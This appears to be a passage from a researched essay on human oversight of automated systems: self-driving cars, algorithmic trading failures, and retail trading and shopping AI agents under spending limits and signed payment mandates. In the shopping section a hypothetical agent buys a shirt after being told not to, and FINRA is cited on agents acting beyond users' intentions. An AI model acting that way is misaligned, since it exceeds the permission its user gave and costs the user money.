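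Waymo employees wrote the study, and Waymo publishes the running count. The insurer Swiss Re found a similar advantage in liability claims over 25 million miles, but Waymo staff co-wrote that study too. Outsiders can check the crashes, because companies must report them to NHTSA, but they rely on Waymo for the mileage. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Still, the difference is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it. The figures can't show how Waymo's cars would compare with the same cars supervised by an attentive driver.

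### Giving up the route one turn at a time

Drivers handed route planning to machines long before they handed over steering, and in smaller steps. With a paper map, drivers planned the route themselves. Early navigation software planned it for them, but they still had to compare its plan with a map. Once a voice announced each turn, they only had to make the turns. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also steers. According to Tesla's November release notes, the software now learns how to handle the start and end of a trip from the whole fleet's route preferences, and later releases will do the same for the rest of the journey.

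At each step a person has less reason to learn the area. Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk routes in an unfamiliar town with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after someone had walked the route with them. The GPS users walked further, stopped more often and drew poorer maps afterwards. This resembles what Endsley and Kiris found, since people who received directions passively took in less about where they were.

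It is harder to establish whether the habit damages spatial memory in general. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those with more GPS experience over their lifetimes did worse when they had to find their own way in a virtual environment. They retested 13 people three years later and found that the heavier users had declined more, though that is a very small sample for a claim about decline. The drivers who used GPS more did not report a poorer sense of direction to begin with, which counts against the idea that poor navigators simply rely on it more.

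Later work links GPS use to poorer navigation, but gives weaker evidence that GPS is the cause. Miola and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, pooled earlier studies and found that heavier users tended to have a somewhat poorer sense of direction and to know their surroundings less well. The correlations were small. Most of the studies measured people only once, so they can't show whether poor navigators use GPS more, GPS makes people poorer navigators, or both. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to drive with or without directions for months.

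Directions can also help people learn a route. When Wunderlich and Gramann (2021) added landmarks to ordinary turn instructions, such as the name of a building at the corner, people remembered more of the route. The instructions were no harder to follow, so designers can apparently preserve some navigation skill without making people do the navigating themselves.

Drivers occasionally die following directions from navigation devices. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, collected 158 news reports of serious incidents linked to these devices. Many happened because the software lacked information about a road, such as its surface, its width or the height of a bridge. In September 2022 Philip Paxson died when he drove off a collapsed bridge at night in Hickory, North Carolina. His family claims in a lawsuit that Google Maps had directed him over it, although the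 bridge had been down for nine years and people had reported the error. We can't tell from news reports how many people navigation devices have saved, for instance by keeping drivers from reading a map at the wheel.

A driver can catch a wrong turn from route guidance much more easily than an automated car's failure to brake, because a driver following directions is still looking at the road. At Hickory, though, the driver would have had to see a missing bridge in the dark. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers could have checked their display against lights, buoys and breaking water, but they trusted the display.

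### Who answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties legal responsibility to who has to watch. A car counts as self-driving under the Act only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

When driver assistance is on, British law still treats the person at the wheel as the driver in every respect. If the car runs a red light, the driver has committed the offence, even if the software drove it through. The maker may still be liable for a defective product. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone.

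The Act calls the person at the wheel of a conditionally automated car the "user-in-charge". While an authorised system is driving, this person can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and they must take over when the car issues a "transition demand". The demand must give them enough time to respond, and the car must deal safely with a failure to do so. Once the time runs out, they are legally the driver again. They can therefore be held responsible for what happens after they ignore a proper demand, but not for missing a danger that the car didn't warn them about.

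In driverless operation, a licensed operator oversees the journey, and the company behind the self-driving system must keep the car safe and legal throughout. Nobody in the car is in charge, so passengers have no more responsibility for the driving than they would on a bus.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays injured people before fault is settled. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker.

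The Act sets a safety standard at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" and makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. The Chinese article reports that NHTSA's July letter lists 15 marketing statements by Tesla and Musk, and that the agency is asking whether they implied more automation than the car had. The British government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to test these divisions.

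### Comparing like roads

Nobody has yet properly compared supervised and driverless cars, and the Cybercab's crash record shows why this is difficult. In the Cybercab's first two months of carrying passengers, Tesla reported four crashes of the driverless version, all below five miles an hour, and four of test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, according to NHTSA data cited in Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). One of the supervised cars crashed at 53 miles an hour on a highway in Philadelphia. The driverless cars kept to slow city streets, and the mileage isn't given for either group, so the equal counts don't show which arrangement is safer.

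Even crash rates per mile can mislead when the cars being compared drive on different mixes of roads. Suppose supervised cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, while driverless cars crash 0.8 and 3 times. If supervised cars do 80% of their miles on motorways and driverless cars do 95% of theirs in cities, the overall rates are 1.6 for supervised cars and about 2.9 for driverless cars, which makes driverless cars look almost twice as dangerous although they are safer on both kinds of road.

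A fair comparison needs miles and crashes for each arrangement, sorted by road type, speed, weather and time of day, with one definition of a crash. It also needs to include crashes that happen just after the driver takes over. Otherwise, if a system disengaged a second before impact, the crash would be counted as the human's. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks about any crash in poor visibility in which the system was engaged at any point from 15 seconds before the crash. It also requests Tesla's monthly mileage since July 2024 by model and driving mode, including manual driving. It asks for the road type in each crash but not the mileage on each type, so even a complete answer wouldn't give crash rates for each type.

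The comparison also requires a lot of driving. If supervised cars crash once per million miles, detecting that driverless cars crash half as often takes about 47 million miles in each group, and detecting a one-fifth reduction takes about 350 million. Deaths are much rarer, at roughly 1.25 per 100 million miles on American roads. Detecting a halving in deaths would take nearly four billion miles in each group, so researchers will have to rely on injuries and airbag deployments for years.

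Companies that operate driverless taxis could run the best test. They usually start in a new city with safety drivers in their cars. Once a company was ready to remove them, it could spend a few months choosing at random which cars carry one, on the same streets and at the same hours. That would measure what a trained, paid watcher adds. To find out what an ordinary owner adds, researchers would need the same records from private cars, including how often owners intervened and what the software would have done if they hadn't. Tesla could estimate that last part by replaying recorded interventions in simulation, but outsiders would need access to the recordings before they could rely on the answer.

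## Can limits set in advance replace a watcher? Automated trading

A trading program can send thousands of orders in the few seconds a driver may have to take over from a car. Nobody can approve that many orders one by one, and a person watching sees most of them only after they are sent. Trading firms therefore rely on limits that people set beforehand and software enforces while the program runs.

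For most of the twentieth century, people handled each order. An investor phoned a broker, who judged how to spread a large order over the day. Dealers called market makers set the prices at which they would buy or sell, and changed them by hand. Programs now do much of this work. Some split a large order into many small ones and choose when to send each, and others update quotes within milliseconds. According to the report *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, electronic dealers displaced most traditional ones by making trading cheaper for investors.

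A person can approve an order that a program partly determined. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance for the national authorities that supervise automated trading (ESMA, 2026). JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic if a program determines any detail of the order, such as its price or timing, even when a person intervenes. The exceptions are programs that only route orders or process completed trades.

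### A program that ignored the price

On 6 May 2010 American share prices were already falling because of bad news about European debt. At 2.32 pm a group of mutual funds began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares they owned. E-Minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the report on that afternoon by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The funds could have hired an intermediary or entered the orders by hand, but they chose a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. When the same seller had earlier combined manual orders with programs that considered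 price and time, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They soon tried to sell them but found too few other buyers, so they sold to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under a 9% rule, a program would respond to that volume by selling about 2,400 more contracts, although hardly anyone had wanted the earlier ones. The program obeyed its limit throughout, but the limit was based on trading volume, while the funds presumably cared about the price they got.

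The E-Mini fell by about 3% in four minutes and by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. In a letter about that day, CME Group, which owns the exchange, reported that trading resumed at 1,056.75 and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of nearly 4%. The price recovered even though the funds' program was still selling.

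CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can test what would have happened without it, but the regulators also concluded that a pause can help. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting other programs send buy orders. The funds' program was probably not the only cause of the fall. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on that day.

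Pauses also did harm that afternoon. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy individual shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation. When many stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The firms' pauses left sellers free to keep selling to whoever remained, which they can't do when an exchange pauses all trading.

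### Knight's disconnected limit

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces Knight's collapse on 1 August 2012 to one server out of eight. A technician had installed new software on the other seven, but the eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The function originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not test the function again.

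When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market without a count to stop it. Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would have let nearly all of them through.

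Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up. Their monitoring screen relied on people to spot problems, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that worked, which set off the old function on those as well. Nobody had given them clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

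Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the position grew steadily, it grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have tripped in the first second. Knight did use automatic limits elsewhere. Some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down on their own after losing too much.

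### 711 warnings on a bank holiday

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box and created an order to sell $444 billion of shares, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The trader checked a field that should have shown the order's value, but its data feed was down, so the software multiplied the units by a default price of −1. The field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale.

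A box then appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) attributes 65 of them to hard limits, which blocked any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares in a single company and removed $248 billion from the sale. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them all at once. One of these should have shown the total value because it exceeded $100 million, but without the data feed the warning said only that the value "cannot be found". A final box showed the total still to be sold, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

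Other automatic controls suspended most of what remained, but the program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. European share prices dropped sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it passed on none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software had filtered out most of the warnings. The trader noticed the mistake on a separate risk display, which showed a large and growing bet on falling European prices where the trader expected the opposite. As with the false missile alarm of 1980, somebody found the error by looking at information from a different source.

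Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of such orders since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup added it there 11 days after the incident. But $4 billion is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If a trader added one extra zero to the intended amount, the $580 million order would be below the new limit and trigger only soft warnings.

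A hard limit has to be higher than the largest order the firm might legitimately want to place, so it stops only enormous mistakes and leaves moderate ones to warnings. *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the design of the warning box may have trained traders to override warnings without reading them, a form of approval fatigue.

Limits also go out of date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. The FCA found that the old setting would have reduced the sales. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of nearly £62 million.

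### Limits, kill switches and pauses in the rules

American brokers must check orders before they reach the market, under a rule the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong. The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers can't loosen them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

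Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule, and it paid $12 million (SEC, 2013). Its chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the collapse. The certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying, because of a drafting error that he and eight senior employees overlooked.

The rule exists to limit the broker's exposure. It should stop customers from trading with money they don't have, but they can still lose what is in their accounts.

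The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) adds a kill switch. A trading firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of the unfilled orders it has sent to a market. It must also know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel the right ones. The regulation also requires checks before an order goes out, alerts during trading, and risk checks afterwards.

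A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, and like a takeover in a car, it usually depends on a person deciding to act. At Knight's pace, the 2.7 seconds that an average driver needs to take over would have added more than $6 million to the position. A limit connected to the order system acts without anyone having to notice a problem. Firms still need the switch for problems that their limits don't cover, such as the remainder of Citigroup's sale.

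Exchanges and regulators can also limit the market as a whole. Market-wide pauses already existed in 2010, but the overall fall wasn't large enough to trigger them. The SEC then introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. It later replaced this with moving price bands, which block trades outside a set range but let trading continue inside it. Regulators also lowered the threshold for the first market-wide pause to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. Four such pauses took place in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

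### Trading agents for ordinary investors

Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, let technically minded customers connect their own AI agents in May 2026. In late September it began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers ready-made agents that run on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A customer can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or set up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions are met. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a Loop can also look for opportunities while the customer sleeps.

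Robinhood gives the agent a separate account, which should confine its mistakes to the money the customer puts there, and lets the customer limit how much it trades at a time. By default the customer has to approve each transaction but can switch approval off, according to the German article *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot* (Hammer, 2026). A customer who wants the agent to trade overnight presumably has to switch it off, since they can't approve trades while asleep. Several European brokers require the customer to approve every order and don't let them switch approval off.

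By late September more than 150,000 customers, about 0.5% of Robinhood's total, had opened accounts for agents of the earlier, more technical kind. Robinhood counts nearly 30 million transactions by agents a day, or about 200 for each of those accounts. It isn't clear what counts as a transaction, and at that rate some may be requests for information or cancelled orders. If a customer had to approve 200 a day and took eight seconds over each, as Yan's volunteers did with their imaginary assistant, they would spend about 27 minutes a day approving them.

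Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that introduced its own agent tool in June, relies more on limits. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that in November it added caps on each trade and on how much the agent can trade in 24 hours, along with an "auto-stop". If the portfolio falls by more than a percentage the user chooses, the agent stops trading until the user turns it back on in the app. Coinbase also plans to let users decide which kinds of asset an agent may trade.

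The agent cannot exceed these limits, but the user can raise them at any time. Under Rule 15c3-5, the broker controls the limits because the SEC wanted to protect brokers and the wider market from bad orders. When only the customer's own money is at risk, the customer controls them.

### Who bears the loss

Hammer reports that Robinhood's terms leave all the risk of an agent's trades with the customer. The company says it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents, and warns that Loops may carry out trades even when markets are extremely volatile. Robinhood compares an agent's suggestions and actions to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison fits suggestions better than actions, because a friend can't place an order in somebody else's account. Robinhood also chooses the available models and default settings, and it earns money when customers trade.

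On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about these products, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). They were concerned that brokers might avoid their usual duties to investors by calling agents third-party tools. They also asked whether anyone could hold the AI's developers accountable, and gave the SEC until 31 July to reply.

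The description matters because American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. If an agent's choice counts as the broker's recommendation, the broker needs a reason to believe it suits the customer, whereas a customer using an agent that is merely a tool is in the same position as someone who picked the share alone. The lawmakers urged the SEC to revive a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software, which it had withdrawn in June 2025. Rules written before retail agents existed therefore still mainly govern the question.

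The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, says its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA listed agents that act without human approval, or beyond what the user intended, among the risks for firms to consider. It suggested that firms decide where to keep a person in the loop, record what agents do and restrict their actions. This advice mainly concerns agents that brokers use in their own business. Brokers' obligations to customers who run their own agents are less clear.

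European law leaves a similar gap. The duty to have a kill switch falls on trading firms, and the EU regulator's February guidance isn't binding. However, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat the guidance as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

### Losing an account ten dollars at a time

A cap on the size of each trade does not cap total losses. Suppose a customer gives an agent $10,000 and allows it to spend no more than $500 on any one purchase. The agent makes 40 purchases of $500 a day, sells each holding soon afterwards, and loses an average of 2% each time to fees and bad timing. It never breaks the cap and loses only about $10 on a typical trade, but it loses $400 a day, or $8,000 after 20 trading days.

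Suppose the customer can also cap purchases at $2,000 a day, and can have the agent stop once the account has lost 20%.

| Limits in force | Loss per day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per purchase | $400 | The account has lost $8,000 after 20 days |
| $500 per purchase, $2,000 a day | $40 | The account has lost $800 after 20 days and $8,000 after 200 |
| $500 per purchase, stop at a 20% loss | $400 | The agent stops on day 5, with $2,000 lost |
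| All three | $40 | The agent stops on day 50, with $2,000 lost |

The daily cap only slows the losses, which gives the customer more time to notice them. The automatic stop ends them because it is the only limit based on the loss itself, but it protects the account only once. If the customer restarts the agent after each stop and the software measures the next 20% from the new balance, the account falls to $8,000, then $6,400, $5,120 and $4,096. By the fourth stop, the customer has restarted the agent three times and lost 59% of the original balance.

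The stop is also less useful against a sudden loss. The same agent could put the whole $10,000 into one cryptocurrency in five days, in 20 purchases of $500, without breaking either cap. If the price halves overnight, the stop takes effect after the account has lost $5,000. The agent then stops placing trades, presumably including sales, so the customer still owns the falling asset and has to decide what to do with it. A rule that no asset may make up more than 10% of the account would have limited that loss to about $500. Coinbase's planned controls are cruder, since they would restrict whole categories, such as cryptocurrency or shares.

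### Many agents, one signal

Limits on one account also do little about what many accounts do together. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns that autonomous AI systems could make price swings worse in times of stress if they respond to the same signals in similar ways, as Hammer reports. The members of Congress raised the same risk in their letter. Agents that run on a handful of models and read the same data might well reach the same conclusion at about the same time, without communicating.

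If 1% of Robinhood's customers had agents, and each agent sold $5,000 of the same group of shares within 15 minutes, they would sell about $1.45 billion in total, roughly what Citigroup sold by mistake in Europe. Prices might move less, because the American market is much larger and Citigroup's error fell on a quiet morning. But each sale could comply with its customer's cap, and no broker would have a reason to reject it.

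Individual safeguards might add to the pressure on a falling market. During the 2010 flash crash, many small investors had stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically when it falls to a chosen price. The falling market triggered these orders, and the resulting sales pushed some prices lower still. Coinbase's auto-stop halts trading instead of selling, but if thousands of buying agents stopped together, the market would lose buyers, as it did when firms paused during the crash. Only an exchange or a regulator sees enough of the market to set a limit on the total, and the pauses they use respond to falling prices, whatever caused the fall.

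So far, the case that retail agents herd rests mostly on reasoning about how they work. Customers' different instructions might instead make their agents less alike than human investors, who often rush into the same popular shares.

### Instructions that don't fit into a number

A limit works well when the thing to avoid can be measured as the order goes out. Software can check an order's value, price and asset type, or the number of trades in an hour, against a preset limit every time and at any speed, which no monitoring team could match. With the right limits in the right place, Knight and Citigroup would have lost little or nothing.

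An instruction such as "put my savings into something safe" is harder to translate into limits. The customer could forbid options and cryptocurrency and allow no more than 5% in any company. The agent could still buy shares in 20 airlines, each within the limit, and lose a third of the money when fuel prices jump. A limit on each industry would close that gap, but other gaps would need more rules, and a customer who could foresee them all would hardly need an agent. Every rule also allows some trades that the customer would have refused and blocks a few that they would have welcomed.

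Stopping isn't always safe either. A heating agent that stops leaves a house at the wrong temperature, but a trading agent that stops might have sold one investment and not yet bought its replacement. If the mutual funds in 2010 had set a lowest acceptable price, their program would have stopped selling as the market fell, and they would have kept much of the risk they were trying to get rid of as it grew.

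These are reasons to think limits can replace the person who watches for runaway orders, but not the person who judges whether a trade makes sense. Professional firms still employ people to make that judgment. A retail customer who turns off approval leaves it entirely to the agent.

### Evidence on what customers earn

The adoption figures count accounts and transactions, and don't show whether customers made money. There is some reason to worry, because agents make frequent trading effortless, and frequent trading has usually been bad for small investors. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Barber and Odean studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. Those that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. This result may not carry over to agents, because trading is much cheaper now and agents might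 spare people some familiar mistakes, such as selling in a panic.

Brokers could test this by experiment. When customers open an agent account, the broker could randomly assign them one of several default settings: approval of every trade, a daily cap, an automatic stop, or only the cap on each trade. Customers could still change the settings. After a year, the broker would compare returns after fees and the cost of running the agent, and count how many customers lost more than half their money. It would also record how often each limit stopped an agent and what the customer did next. The results would have to include closed accounts, since people who lose heavily are the most likely to leave.

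If returns vary between customers by about 30 percentage points, which is a guess, detecting a difference of two points would take about 3,500 accounts in each group. More would be needed if agents trade alike, because the accounts would then be less independent, but Robinhood already had 150,000 accounts. The comparison should also cover several kinds of market, because almost any setting would look good in a year of rising prices, and an automatic stop is most useful when prices fall.

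Regulators could require at least the simplest of these figures. Since 2018, firms in the EU that sell contracts for difference, a risky way to bet on prices with borrowed money, have had to publish the percentage of their retail customers who lose money. When the EU's markets regulator introduced the rule, it found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money. It also limited borrowing and required firms to close customers' positions after heavy losses, and customers can't switch off these protections. A similar figure for agent accounts would let people compare brokers before they turn off approval.

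Regulators would need different data to check Breeden's concern that agents may move together. They would have to know which orders came from an agent and which model it ran on. Trading firms in Europe already have to trace each order to the program behind it, but a retail broker may see only a customer's account, especially when the agent runs on the customer's own computer.

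## Does permission to pay show what the buyer wanted? Shopping agents

A shopping agent can work under the same kinds of limits as a trading agent, but shoppers care about more than price. Someone who asks for wireless headphones under $150 may also want a pair that fits small ears and arrives before a flight. Payment systems can check who authorized a payment and how large it was, but their records contain much less about whether the agent bought what the person wanted.

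### One purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. It lets dots, the company's personal agents, buy things with a user's card. It is open to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who have an American-issued card.

Suppose one of them asks a dot for those headphones and sets a price limit. The dot searches, compares and chooses the brand, the model and the shop. Before paying, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* describes, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) claims that ChatGPT Wallet is the first wallet to require a security check for every purchase while hiding the real card details from the agent.

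The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, neither the agent nor the shop ever sees the real card. The approval also records what the user allowed the agent to buy. The user still has to look for the shop's confirmation, because an approved payment doesn't always result in an order. Fraud software may decline a purchase because an agent made it.

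If the headphones arrive broken, the user can dispute the charge as with any card payment. The shop remains responsible for delivery and returns.

The conditions for a human in the loop are fairly good here. The user makes one decision instead of forty, and the screen shows the amount, which Citibank's warning did not. But the user sees only the pair that the dot picked.

OpenAI doesn't intend to keep asking users to approve every purchase. It expects them to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, product categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, welcomes this. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), she calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster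 checkout button". But when the user approves an instruction instead of a purchase, the instruction has to cover everything the user would have noticed on the screen.

### Nine pizzas and a limit at the bank

A British trial put the spending limit at the customer's bank. TrueLayer, which connects shops to bank accounts, ran it with Lloyds and the pizza chain Papa John's in a Financial Conduct Authority test programme. The customer told Papa John's agent about the occasion and the group's dietary needs. The agent suggested nine mini margherita pizzas, the group confirmed the order, and the agent took payment directly from the customer's account, as TechRadar's *This is possibly the last Black Friday as we know it* describes.

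The customer had set up a mandate once in the banking app, with limits per payment and per month. The agent never received a password. The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* (2026) explains that the bank checks every payment against the mandate and declines anything above a limit, whatever the agent does. The customer can cancel the mandate at any time, through the shop or the bank.

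A limit like this works even if somebody hijacks the agent. Suppose the customer allows £50 per order and £150 a month. A faulty agent could then waste at most £150 in a month. But the bank would still pay for £30 of ham pizzas for a party of vegetarians, because it checks the amount and the merchant, not the toppings. The trial didn't test whether the limits are enough without confirmation, because the group confirmed the pizzas.

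Neely (2026), in *The first agent payment was a pizza*, notes that the agent belonged to Papa John's and compares it to a sales channel, since it shaped which options the customer saw. A seller's agent has little reason to suggest eight pizzas when nine would sell, and the mandate covers either order.

Bank mandates fit some purchases better. In September GoCardless, another payment company, launched an agent that lets people set up a regular donation to Trussell, a food bank charity. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) concludes that bank payments suit agents best. Both companies sell bank payments in competition with cards, so they were likely to reach that conclusion. It is plausible for regular donations, because once a donor has picked a charity, an amount and a schedule, the agent has almost nothing left to get wrong.

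### What a signed mandate contains

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners. It is a shared format for agents, shops and payment companies, and is meant to record more of the buyer's request. Its mandates carry digital signatures, which show who signed a document and reveal any later change to it.

If the buyer is present, the agent brings back a cart, the shop signs it to guarantee the items and the price, and the buyer signs the same cart. If the buyer won't be there, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, which contains the agent's written description of the request, conditions such as a price limit, and an expiry time. The agent may later complete a purchase if the cart meets those conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether a person was present.

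Without something like this, it can be hard to reconstruct what happened. Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a shirt under $30 and tells it not to buy one. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has an accurate record of an order from the user's account, the agent company has one of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has one of the charge.

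This can happen because websites often let an agent in through a standing permission that the user gave weeks earlier. The permission covers the checkout, while the instruction not to buy stays inside the agent company's system. Luitel proposes that the agent company turn each request into limits that the shop and the payment service can check. For the shirt, these might be 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no transfer of the power to buy to another agent. The user would approve the limits before the agent started, and software would check them before every action.

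That would probably have stopped the shirt, because "don't buy" is a simple rule. A mistaken choice is harder to stop.

### Valid signatures on the wrong ink

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy black ink for the printer, for less than $40, by Friday. The agent looks through old orders, finds a printer from 2022 and doesn't know that the user has since replaced it. It writes "one black cartridge for the user's printer, under $40, delivered by Friday". The user reads this, finds it correct and signs. The agent orders a cartridge for the old printer at $34. The cartridge arrives on Thursday and doesn't fit the new printer.

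| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate, signed by the user | The user wanted black ink on these terms and let the agent buy it | Which printer the user meant |
| Cart, signed by the shop | The shop offered this cartridge for $34, with delivery on Thursday | Whether the cartridge fits |
| Payment mandate, for the card network and bank | An agent paid while the user was away | Whether the agent chose well |
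| Delivery record | The shop sent what the agent ordered | Whether the user can use it |

Every signature is valid and nobody broke a limit. The records are still useful because they rule out a thief, a dishonest shop and a change to the order. They also place the mistake between the first row and the second, when the agent decided which printer was "the user's printer". Someone judging the dispute would need the agent's own log to see why it chose that one.

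A mandate that named the printer's model would have prevented this mistake, because the shop's software could have rejected the cart. But the user would have had to look up the model, or the agent would have had to ask for it. Asking seems worthwhile here, since the user can easily answer.

Users can also make mistakes cheaper to correct by requiring that anything the agent buys be refundable, which the first published version of Google's protocol supports through an optional field. In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 budget books a family holiday with non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend, a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and no checked bags, because it accepted a counteroffer from the airline's agent. The refund condition would have saved most of the cost of the flights, but the agent could still have booked a hotel far from the beach unless the family had told it they wanted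 to be close.

Wagman concludes that a mandate should also record priorities, acceptable trade-offs and the conditions under which the agent must ask. She is right that a spending limit doesn't show enough of what the buyer wants, but a longer list means the agent saves the buyer less work.

### How agents choose

A mandate also can't show whether the agent compared the products fairly. Researchers have tested this in made-up shops, where they can move a product around the page without changing anything else.

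In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues gave agents a mock shopping site and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels. Like people, the agents generally favoured lower prices and higher ratings, but some models did so much more strongly than others. All the models favoured the top row, though they differed in which column they favoured. They avoided products labelled "sponsored" and preferred ones the site endorsed. When a seller's agent made small changes to a product description, some products gained a substantial share of sales.

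A shopping agent that marks down every sponsored product will sometimes pass over the best one, even though avoiding them may seem loyal to the buyer. The label shows who paid for the position, not whether the product is good.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, had customers' agents negotiate with businesses' agents. All the models tested tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

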